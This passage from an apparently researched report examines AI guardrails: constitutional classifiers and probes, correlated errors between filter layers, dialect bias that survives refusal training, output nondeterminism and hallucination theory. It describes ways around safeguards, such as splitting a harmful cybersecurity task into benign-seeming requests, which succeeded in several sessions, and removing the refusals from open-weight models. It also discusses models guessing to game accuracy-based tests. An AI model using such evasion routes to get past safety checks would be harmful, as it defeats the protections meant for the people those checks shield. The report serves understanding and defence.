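The best-documented guardrail in current use is designed to stop models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic builds it from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not discuss. A language model uses these rules to write examples of allowed and forbidden exchanges, and Anthropic then trains classifiers on these examples. When the rules change, Anthropic can generate new examples.

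The first version put one classifier on prompts and another on replies. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, blocking about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computing power than running it alone. On 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chatbot service, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

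In 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a successor that judges the prompt and reply together. Testers had found ways to make each half look harmless by itself. Reading both halves with a large classifier raised the computing cost by half, so they put a much cheaper check in front. This check is a linear probe, which uses numbers that the model has already computed while writing:

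P(harmful) = σ(w · activity + b)

The probe multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a learned weight in w, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability with the function σ. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, this kind of probe would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

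The probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The system then decides whether to block an exchange using a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. During a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Used alone, the probe would have to raise far fewer false alarms to be tolerable.

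| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Result against attacks | success rate cut from 86% to 4.4% | one serious breach in about 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals | 0.38 points more | 0.05% of traffic |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |

The two results against attacks come from different tests. For the 2026 version, people spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about weapons. A serious breach meant an attack that worked on more than five of the questions, giving at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would. Testers found one serious breach in 198,000 attempts, and found no attack that worked on all eight questions. In similar tests of the older design, they had found 13 serious breaches in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would have expected about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The new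 system is probably harder to break, but a single breach is limited evidence.

The size of the fall in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, to about 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues give a rate of 0.073% for the version of the older design that they tested, so much of the improvement came before the new design. These rates are very low for the average user but may be much higher for a biologist. If 1% of traffic (an invented figure) were about biology and every refusal fell there, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the system refused one biology question in 20. A low average rate could therefore still leave some users with the kind of complaints that led Anthropic to loosen Fable 5's safeguards.

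None of these figures concerns stereotypes. A system trained to detect help with weapons is not designed to flag a story in which every nurse is a woman, and a developer would find it hard to write a rule that did. Each such story is acceptable on its own, and the problem is the proportion of the model's stories that portray nurses this way.

### Which layers developers combine

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes controls at every stage. Anthropic filtered the training data with classifiers, among other methods, and then fine-tuned the model towards the values in a written constitution. A system prompt adds safety instructions on Anthropic's own website, claude.ai. Fable 5.1 also has a probe and classifier for cybersecurity, modelled on the ones above. On most interfaces, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests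 they flag. Anthropic also monitors use afterwards. Anthropic doesn't state in the card how much text the filters removed or what kind of text they were meant to remove.

Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also filters in two tiers. A fast classifier first detects whether an exchange has anything to do with biology, and a classifier that uses more compute checks those that do. Anthropic's first tier screens for attempts to misuse the model rather than for a topic.

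Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 show how much a system prompt can reduce harmful replies. The company sent the model harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas, with the production guardrails turned off. Without a system prompt, 5.33% of replies were harmful. Adding the claude.ai system prompt reduced that to 0.47% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 0.34%. Many of the failures were mild. In one case, the model declined to name a drug dose but explained how to make an injection safer, and the strict grading counted that as harmful.

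The ranking of two models can even reverse. Fable 5.1 did worse than Claude Opus 5 without a system prompt (94.67% against 96.34%) but better on claude.ai (99.53% against 98.54%). At least by this test, Fable 5.1's better result on the website was not due to Anthropic training it more thoroughly to refuse.

Guardrails that check one exchange at a time can miss a harmful task split across several requests, and more training examples may not fix this. Outside testers of Fable 5.1 split some cybersecurity tasks into requests that were each defensive or educational, and never told the model the overall aim. They got working attacks in four of ten such sessions, always with the help of a second, weaker model, even though each reply was within the rules. Filters that check fine-tuning examples one at a time have the same weakness.

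### When layers share errors

Adding layers helps most when each one catches what the others miss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model still writes 2,000 harmful drafts after filtering and refusal training. A guardrail that catches 95% of them lets 100 through. If half the drafts are subtle, and the guardrail catches 95% of the obvious ones but only 60% of the subtle ones, it lets through 50 obvious drafts and 400 subtle ones, for a total of 450.

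The developer now adds a second guardrail with the same catch rates. The table shows two possible results.

| Guardrails | Obvious drafts through | Subtle drafts through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50 | 400 | 450 |
| Two, with unrelated errors within each kind | 2 or 3 | 160 | about 163 |
| Two, with identical errors | 50 | 400 | 450 |

Even in the middle row, two guardrails together miss more than the roughly 101 drafts a developer might predict by squaring one guardrail's 22.5% miss rate. The first guardrail removes nearly all the obvious drafts, so most of those that reach the second are subtle, and both guardrails are bad at catching subtle drafts. Data filters and refusal training also leave a larger share of subtle drafts. If they mainly remove open abuse, a guardrail will do worse on what is left than it did in a test full of open abuse.

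Some evidence suggests that real layers do overlap. The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues compared three guardrails with Shutterstock's list of mostly sexual words. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

An agreement score of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. The blocklist scored 0.25 with Llama-Guard and 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. These scores are high given that the blocklist is a list of words and the guardrails are 8-billion-parameter models that can use the whole sentence. The other three filters agreed only weakly with the guardrails.

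Some of the agreement between the blocklist and the guardrails must be about harmless text. The two human annotators would have kept 91.3% of the text that guardrails flagged, a large share even allowing for the many disputed sentences in that sample. Agreement alone wouldn't show this, since two accurate systems would also agree. The blocklist could therefore remove a sentence about a transgender woman's life from the training data, so that the model learns less about people like her, and the guardrail could then block a similar sentence when the model writes one.

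The guardrails also covered some of the filters' gaps. Each guardrail marked as unsafe between 1.5% and 4.2% of the sentences that no filter had flagged. Over two-thirds of those that Llama-Guard marked involved intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters was built to detect. Layers with different purposes can complement each other, but they do little about a stereotype that none of them is built to detect.

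Developers can combine controls that miss different attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that two ordinary classifiers together blocked only slightly more jailbreaks than one, while a probe combined with one classifier worked much better. The two classifiers ranked the attacks similarly, and the probe's ranking differed more from theirs, even though it had learned from the same data. This is probably because the probe uses the model's internal activity, while both classifiers use only the text.

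### Prejudice that refusal training leaves in place

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested whether training on human feedback removes racial prejudice or only hides it. They never mentioned race. They gave models a text in African American Language, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", or its equivalent in standard American English, and asked what the writer was like. For each trait, such as "lazy", they calculated

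association = average of log [P(trait | dialect text) / P(trait | standard text)]

This is an association as this report uses the term, expressed as a ratio rather than a difference. One set of texts paired 2,019 tweets with translations that had the same meaning.

The 12 model versions, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, linked the dialect with words like "ignorant" and "lazy". These words were closer to the stereotypes white American students reported in the 1930s than to those in recent surveys. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of dialect speakers and 62.1% of the others. When the crime was first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of dialect speakers and 22.8% of the others.

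To see what feedback training changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, the only one of the two that had received it. They rated each model's top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named African Americans, the average rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. When the prompt used African American dialect without naming the group, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be due to chance. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback training.

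Their explanation is that people recognise open racism, so developers filter it out and raters mark it down, but few people think to check how a model treats a dialect. The formula for preference training suggests a further reason: raters compare replies to the same prompt, but dialect prejudice appears only when someone compares replies to two different prompts. A rater who sees one tweet and a middling judgement of its writer has no reason to object. Reward models may add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites a study by Mire and colleagues in which such models were about 4% less accurate on average with African American Language and often preferred other text to it.

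The prejudice has also turned up in newer models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model on the same 2,019 pairs. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. All three tended to rate the dialect version as less articulate and less intelligent. When a model rated both versions together, the gap generally grew, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect was about 52% larger.

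In the side-by-side test, naming the dialect made DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model more biased. This contradicts the earlier study, in which Hofmann and colleagues found that open mentions of race brought out positive answers. The difference may arise because the earlier study named a group of people rather than a dialect, and refusal training may well affect responses to "Black people" but not to the name of a dialect. Still, the result weakens the view that this training removes every prejudice that a prompt names openly.

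Kondapally and colleagues then tried to remove the prejudice by fine-tuning Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. The gap in scores shrank for about half the traits and grew for others, and their paper is inconsistent about which traits improved. Asking the model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results varied with the wording and from run to run.

Meta released Llama 3 70B both before and after fine-tuning, which allows a cleaner comparison. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked both versions whether they agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons and other negative things. Fine-tuning cut agreement from 49.6% to 8.1%. They also tested the models indirectly, by asking them to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". The models matched "black" with the negative word 64.1% of the time before fine-tuning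 and 91.4% after, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased model.

That increase is less alarming than it looks, partly because "black" is also a colour. The tuned model scored almost the same, 93.6%, when the prompt said that "black" and "white" were colours. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake, it scored 38.5%, a slight lean the other way. The base model's scores may also have been near 50% partly because it was worse at following the instructions. Sun and colleagues conclude that the tuned model doesn't register race when the context is ambiguous, so its training against racism has no effect. In a smaller Llama model, replacing the internal activity for "black" and "white" with activity from a prompt about race cut biased answers from 97.3% to 71.2%, which supports their conclusion. But much of the 91.4% could still reflect how people write about the colour.

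*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) followed two small Llama models through this kind of training. Openly stated bias fell, almost to zero in the larger model, while bias in indirect tests stayed about the same. The studies therefore agree that training improves answers to direct questions, but the evidence that it makes hidden bias worse is weaker and inconsistent.

An explicit word often triggers these controls. Haq and Saldías examined more than 24,000 replies from two open models and conclude that safety training responds more to a user who states an identity than to one whose dialect implies it. They represented each dialect with one short instruction, drafted with a language model's help, so real speakers might get different results. Still, the pattern fits the studies above and resembles the weakness of a blocklist, which also depends on particular words.

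### Where guardrails can't help

Most guardrails check for harmful text, so they can't detect bias when a model outputs only a number or a name. Suppose an employer uses a model to score 1,000 job applications, and applicants who write in a certain dialect average 68 out of 100 while equally good applicants average 72. If the employer interviews only those who score above 75, the four-point gap can exclude many people. Ranking applicants is also the kind of side-by-side comparison in which Kondapally and colleagues found the largest bias. No single reply contains anything offensive, so finding the gap requires auditing the model by submitting matched applications and comparing their average scores.

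Output controls also depend on the developer running the service. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the guardrail, write a new system prompt and, with a little further training, undo the refusals. The replies can then include stereotypes and knowledge that the controls had hidden. A data filter offers more protection here because a user can't simply switch it off.

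## Why outputs stay unpredictable after cleaning

Many readers of the 2021 stochastic parrots paper conclude that a model's outputs stay unpredictable however clean its training data is. "Unpredictable" can mean that a model replies differently to a repeated prompt, does something nobody foresaw, or gives a false answer even though everything in its training data was true. Cleaning the data affects each of these differently.

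### Softmax and temperature

Before a system picks the next token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = e^(score of i / T) / [e^(score of token 1 / T) + e^(score of token 2 / T) + …]

T is the temperature, which the developer or user sets. The table shows the probabilities of three tokens with scores of 5, 3 and 0, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary.

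| Score | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69.0% | 87.6% | 98.2% |
| 3 | 25.4% | 11.9% | 1.8% |
| 0 | 5.7% | 0.6% | 0.004% |

A lower temperature favours the most probable token, but the softmax function still gives every token a probability above zero, because e raised to any power is positive. Some samplers therefore exclude the least probable tokens, for example by allowing only the top 50. Without such a cut-off, a service that generates 100 million replies a day will produce a reply with a probability of one in a million about 100 times a day.

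Cleaning the corpus changes the scores, but the system still draws from them in the same way. If the token with a score of 3 were an insult and a filter lowered its score to 0, its probability at T = 1 would fall from 11.9% to about 0.7%. The system would still pick the insult about once in 150 draws.

Lowering the temperature makes replies more consistent, but it can strengthen a stereotype. If a model gives "she" a probability of 0.8 and "he" 0.2 after "The nurse said that", a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "she" to 0.94. At a temperature of 0, the model writes "she" every time, although the corpus favored it only 4 to 1.

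### Different replies at temperature 0

At temperature 0, the system picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, yet the same prompt often gets different replies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and further differences followed.

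Outputs stay unpredictable because computers round numbers. They store only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. The scores a model gives to possible next tokens in one person's reply therefore shift very slightly with the number of other people using the service. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher.

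Thinking Machines Lab found that a model's calculations give identical results every time if the batch is the same. The varying order in which graphics processors may finish simultaneous calculations, which engineers had often blamed for unpredictable outputs, was therefore not the main cause. The lab's researchers rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies then matched. In a test with a smaller model, this change increased the time for 1,000 short replies from 26 seconds to 42.

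Another remedy, from Yuan et al. (2025) in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, is to store a model's parameters in a 16-bit format but calculate with 32 bits, which makes rounding errors smaller. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) treats nondeterminism as a solvable engineering problem and describes a scheme that uses extra computing only for requests that need exact repeatability. Many services have yet to solve the problem, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still described the effect as large enough to invalidate benchmark results that ignore it.

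Above temperature 0, a developer can make the system repeat the same random draws by fixing the seed, the number that starts them. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only the sampling, not rounding. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), rounding can slightly change the token probabilities, and therefore which tokens the system samples.

A model's replies would vary in the same way even if its training text were perfectly clean, and a developer can stop the variation without changing the data. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues for keeping the variation rather than making replies deterministic. Testers have a practical reason to agree, because someone who runs each prompt once at temperature 0 will miss a reply that users at a higher temperature see once in every thousand draws.

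### Prompts that nobody has tried

Even if a model always gives the same reply to a prompt, people may have to run it to find out what the reply is. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. Most would be gibberish, but there are far more sensible ones than anyone could test. Developers have to test a sample and hope that similar prompts get similar replies.

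A small addition to a prompt can affect models quite differently. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, 2026) tested four leading models on 4,326 short factual questions, then repeated the questions with a note saying that only correct answers would earn credit, so the models should always guess. Claude Opus 4.5's share of correct answers rose from 37% to 46%. GPT-5's rose by one percentage point, while Gemini 3 Pro's and Grok 4's stayed the same. Some effect is reasonable because the note changes the task, but the results for the other three models gave no reason to expect a nine-point gain.

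Wording can affect a model's output even when the meaning stays the same. Hofmann and colleagues found this with tweets in two dialects, and Kondapally and colleagues found it with instructions to be fair. There would have been no reason to filter either version of the tweets out of the training data.

Two models can also differ after training on the same corpus. Training starts from random parameters and usually goes through the text in a random order. Many parameter settings fit the corpus about equally well, but they may produce different replies to prompts unlike anything in it. The size of this effect seems to depend on what researchers measure. Trhlik and colleagues got similar results from four training runs on their gender-balanced corpus, but their bias score averages over many test sentences, so differences on single sentences can cancel out. A narrow trait, such as a model's favourite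 animal, which Long and Paulo changed with random numbers, may vary more from run to run.

This makes it hard to predict a filter's effect from a single experiment. Tice and colleagues, for example, trained only one model of each kind, so some of the smaller differences between their models may be due to chance.

Models also combine harmless material in new ways. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, show this with a bigram model, which chooses each item based only on the one before it. They trained it on rows of facts about real films, each listing an actor, a co-star, the film, its director, its genre and its year. If one row has Timothée Chalamet and Zendaya in *Dune: Part Two*, and another has Tom Holland and Zendaya in *Spider-Man: No Way Home*, the model can go from Chalamet to Zendaya and then from Zendaya to *Spider-Man*. Both steps come from true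 rows, but together they put Chalamet in a film he wasn't in.

A transformer takes in much more context and would make this mistake less often. But with either kind of model, a filter can check only the rows in the corpus, not the rows the model might build from them.

### False answers from true data

Researchers call a confident, plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

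False statements in the corpus cause some hallucinations, and cleaning can remove those. But Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would lead to errors even if every statement in the corpus were true. Their proof compares writing with judging. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test if a program counts a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The proof shows that

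error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid answers / number of false answers) − δ

Each mistake the program makes in judging statements corresponds to a mistake the model makes in writing them. If the program accepts a falsehood, the model gives that falsehood a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. If the program rejects a true statement, the model gives that statement too little probability, and most of the missing probability goes to falsehoods.

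A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so the second term is only about 0.5%. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model writes statements to which it assigns a probability above the threshold and how often such statements occur in real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if raising or lowering the total probability of those statements would reduce the training penalty, further training should do so. If δ is zero, a model that misclassifies 20% of birthday statements will be wrong in at least 39% of the birthday statements it writes.

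Models make few spelling or grammar errors because spelling and grammar follow patterns that models can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that is missing from its corpus. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many are missing with a method from Alan Turing, who found that the share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. If a corpus mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, then about 20% of further mentions would be of birthdays not in the corpus. A base model should therefore be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

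The exact theorem subtracts a correction for the size of the sample:

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2 / (number of false answers) − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples. When δ is zero, a 20% share guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million examples and at least about 18% with 100 million. The guaranteed minimum gets close to 20% only when N is very large.

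Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version of the theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover prompts or the answer "I don't know". Miao and Kearns tested the link between rare facts and errors. As the share of film facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the bigram model's rate of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem allows a final rate below 100% because the model also became less calibrated. They found the same upward trend in four small transformers that they fine-tuned on invented biographies.

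The theorem gives a minimum error rate, and real rates can be much higher. Book and article titles tend to appear in many places, so few should occur only once in the training data, yet models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the models store titles badly. A neural network stores them less reliably than a simple database does.

### How cleaning can add errors

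Developers usually delete repeated text when they clean training data, as Google did when it built C4, and this may increase the number of facts that appear only once. Miao and Kearns instead repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in the fine-tuning of a small model. Its rate of false statements fell by about 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions hardly changed. They think repetition moves probability towards facts the model has learned well and away from rare ones, which it can't distinguish from falsehoods.

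The result may not carry over to large models. In two versions of GPT-2, only early repetition reduced false statements, by 8% to 10%, and late repetition increased them. Models may also mention the repeated facts too often. Still, the experiments give reason to doubt that deleting every duplicate always makes a model more reliable.

A filter that removes whole pages can also leave facts with a single mention. If each fact about a community appeared on two pages, and the filter removed each page independently at the 42% rate Dodge and colleagues found for African American Language, about 49% of the facts would be left with one mention and 18% with none. At the 6.2% rate they found for White-aligned English, the figures would be 12% and 0.4%. The theory then predicts that a base model would make up more about the community whose pages are removed at the higher rate, even if nobody wrote anything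 false or hostile. Miao and Kearns did not test this prediction.

### The price of saying "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues' theorem implies that a model without errors can't also be well calibrated, as measured by δ, but it doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Fine-tuning can trade calibration for fewer errors by teaching a model to abstain.

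OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that models keep guessing because most tests reward it. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. The paper compares two OpenAI models on the same factual questions. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 52% and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong. Yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, 24% against 22%, because some of its guesses were right.

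The Nature study also tested a simple remedy in which each model answered a question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table gives the results for the original questions, without any note about scoring. The shares of wrong answers can be calculated from two published scores, one of which subtracts a point for each error.

| Model | Correct, without check | Correct, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
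|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed at least a third of every model's errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the test question. When they did this, the check improved all four models' scores.

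In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) object that abstaining to avoid errors means withholding too many correct answers. A model's confidence can match its average accuracy without separating correct answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to withhold. A common measure of how well confidence separates the two is the chance that a model assigns more confidence to a random correct answer than to a random wrong one. Published values for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance level.

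In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model at 0.71 had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut its errors from 25% to 5%. A model at 0.85 still had to withhold about 28%, and the loss became negligible only from 0.95. Yona and colleagues would rather have models give the answers they are unsure of and say that they are unsure. They acknowledge that other researchers expect better methods to extract more knowledge of what is true from inside a model, but they doubt that this will work for rare facts.

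Two other papers question how much the theory explains. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues blame both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing but don't separate the two by experiment in their 2025 analysis. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) agrees that abstaining helps, but points out that a model can look up the right document and still misread it.

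Training a model to admit when it doesn't know might also reduce stereotyped answers, even if the underlying associations remain. When the text of a BBQ question doesn't contain the answer, a model that guesses anyway is likely to follow those associations.

### How much of the inference survives

No treatment of the corpus can guarantee what a given reply will contain. Readers of the 2021 paper are right about this, but random sampling is a poor reason for it. Developers can turn sampling off, and with more effort they can also remove the rounding differences that make outputs vary.

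Averages over many replies can also be very regular even when single replies are random. The token with a score of 0 in the first table has a probability of 0.59% at T = 1. In a million independent draws, it would come up about 5,900 times, and the count would rarely be off by more than 150. A developer can forecast that total but not any one draw. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) likewise notes that simple counts from the training data can be used to estimate a well-calibrated model's hallucination rate.

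Cleaning can greatly change such rates, as it did for the biology scores of EleutherAI's models and the bias of the BabyLM. This is useful to a developer who wants fewer insults per million replies, even if the model still produces one.

Forecasts based on test prompts assume that future prompts will resemble the ones in the test. Attackers look for prompts that don't, and ordinary users sometimes find them by accident. The better argument that outputs stay unpredictable after cleaning is therefore that nobody can test every prompt and no corpus contains every fact a user may ask about. Both would be true even if the model never made a random choice.
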